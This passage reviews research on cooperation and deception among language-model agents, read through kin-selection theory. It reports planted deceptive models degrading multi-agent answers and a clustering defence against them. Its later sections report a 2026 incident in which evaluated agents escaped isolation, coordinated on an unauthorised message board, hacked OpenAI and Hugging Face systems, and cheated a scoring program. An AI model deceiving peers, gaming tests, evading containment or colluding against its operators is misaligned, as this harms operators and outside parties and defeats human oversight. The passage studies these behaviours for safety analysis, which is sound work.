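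A reading test gave both milder and more severe results. The final model answered multiple-choice questions about a story it could not see, using only the other models' explanations. When those models had all read the whole story and Llama-3.1-70B wrote the final answer, one deceiver in the second layer reduced accuracy from 97.4% to 87.8%. Accuracy fell most, from 92.8% to 44.3%, when each of the other models had read only part of the story, the deceiver ignored the first layer's explanations, and a different model wrote the final answer.

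Wolf and colleagues also tried removing the deceiver's explanation, along with the part of the story it had read. In the worst case, this raised accuracy by 45 percentage points, to about 89%. A missing part therefore lowered accuracy by only 3 or 4 points, compared with almost 50 for a misleading one. This suggests that a mixture of this kind is harmed much less by a model that does no work than by one that works against the others.

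The researchers presented a wrong answer to some of the planted models as correct, and those models argued for it without trying to deceive. With Llama-3.1-70B writing the final answer and the whole story available, one such model lowered accuracy by only 1 point, but six lowered it to 27%. As in Moreddu and Levin's account of cancer, a part can damage the whole without gaining anything. The deliberately deceptive models had no score of their own either, so the experiment tests how well a system withstands bad information, not whether cheating benefits the cheater.

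Accuracy also depended on where the deceivers were, falling to 23% with three in the first layer and to 64% with three in the second. Wolf and colleagues explain that deceivers in the second layer read honest answers from the first, which made their own arguments less deceptive. When the researchers withheld those answers from them, deceivers nearer the end did more damage.

One of the best defences converts the second layer's three answers into numbers that represent their meaning, sorts them into two clusters and discards the smaller one. In the worst case on the reading test, it restored accuracy to 82%, and on the general questions it recovered all of the lost performance. The filter resembles kin discrimination because it excludes answers that differ from the majority. Sorting three different answers into two clusters always leaves one on its own, so the filter discards an answer even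 when all three are honest. If two of the models made the same mistake, it could discard the only correct answer.

### Copies and different models

High relatedness protects cooperation in microbes, so copies of one model might cooperate better than different models do. The main experiments described here do not test this directly, because none compares copies with a mix of models while keeping everything else the same. They do show that sharing a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for cooperation.

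The seven o1-mini agents exploited one another even though they had identical weights and instructions. They had no information that the other players were copies, so they could not use the reasoning Hammond and colleagues describe, in which an agent cooperates because it expects its copy to make the same choice. In Willis and colleagues' shared-resource game, groups of 64 that used only Gemini's Collective strategies achieved just half of the possible welfare. By contrast, El Mir's four different models all hunted stag in 77% of rounds of the basic game without a defector, where each did best if all cooperated.

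Instructions can also matter more than shared weights. Kulshreshtha and colleagues report results for one underlying model at a time, so the uncooperative agent presumably ran on the same model as its partners. This supports the argument that two agents with identical weights may not count as related under Hamilton's rule.

A model's behaviour can also depend on its partners. In El Mir's groups of four, GPT-4o switched permanently to hare in every game where it was an honest player. It did so in 5 of 11 such games in groups of five, and 5 of 16 in groups of six. Both the number of players and the other models had changed, so the reason for the difference is unclear. But a trial that uses only copies of a candidate model may not predict how it will behave alongside other models.

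A more direct test would compare four copies of one model with four different models in the same game, using models that are about equally cooperative. Telling some of the copies that their partners are copies would show whether that information makes them cooperate more.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a much larger group of agents cooperated outside a game. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how its models, during internal tests of their hacking skills, bypassed the controls that isolated them from the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

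Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents, which were supposed to work in isolation from one another, coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. According to UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a Spanish-language account of the findings, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 later joined the attack.

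The agents ran on several models that OpenAI was evaluating, but OpenAI attributes the incident primarily to one internal research model of about the same scale as its GPT-5.6 Sol. The group was therefore probably more like a body dominated by one strain than a pure clone.

This could be evidence that similar agents cooperate more easily against their operator. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* gives that reading some support. It reports OpenAI's finding that the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the incident. Agents with the same training could have brought the same habits to the test, which would make them alike in the trait that mattered.

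But the agents also had a common interest that could explain much of their cooperation. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, writes that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. Sharing such a method takes an agent little effort and can help every other agent facing the same test. When *c* is close to zero, Hamilton's rule favors helping even if *r* is low, so agents built on unrelated models might have shared the method too.

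Baum and colleagues, apparently describing the same evaluation, report that some agents risked their own tasks for the group. A shared interest explains this less well. The agents' similarity could have contributed, but so could instructions or messages that made the group's success seem more important than an agent's own.

About 500 of the agents on the message board did not join the attack, though some may never have had the opportunity. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes one agent that called another's activity malicious and decided not to take part. If that agent ran on the main research model, copies with the same training can respond differently to the same invitation.

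Nobody planted this behaviour, but it is not free-riding, because the agents cooperated with one another and worked against the people running the test. Training could have selected for it if earlier agents scored better by sharing forbidden help. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their investigation cannot settle whether it did. The account of how the behaviour developed in May comes mainly from OpenAI. To measure the effect of similarity, researchers would need to give the same test, in a secure environment, to groups of copies and to groups of models from different developers, and compare how much forbidden help each group shares.
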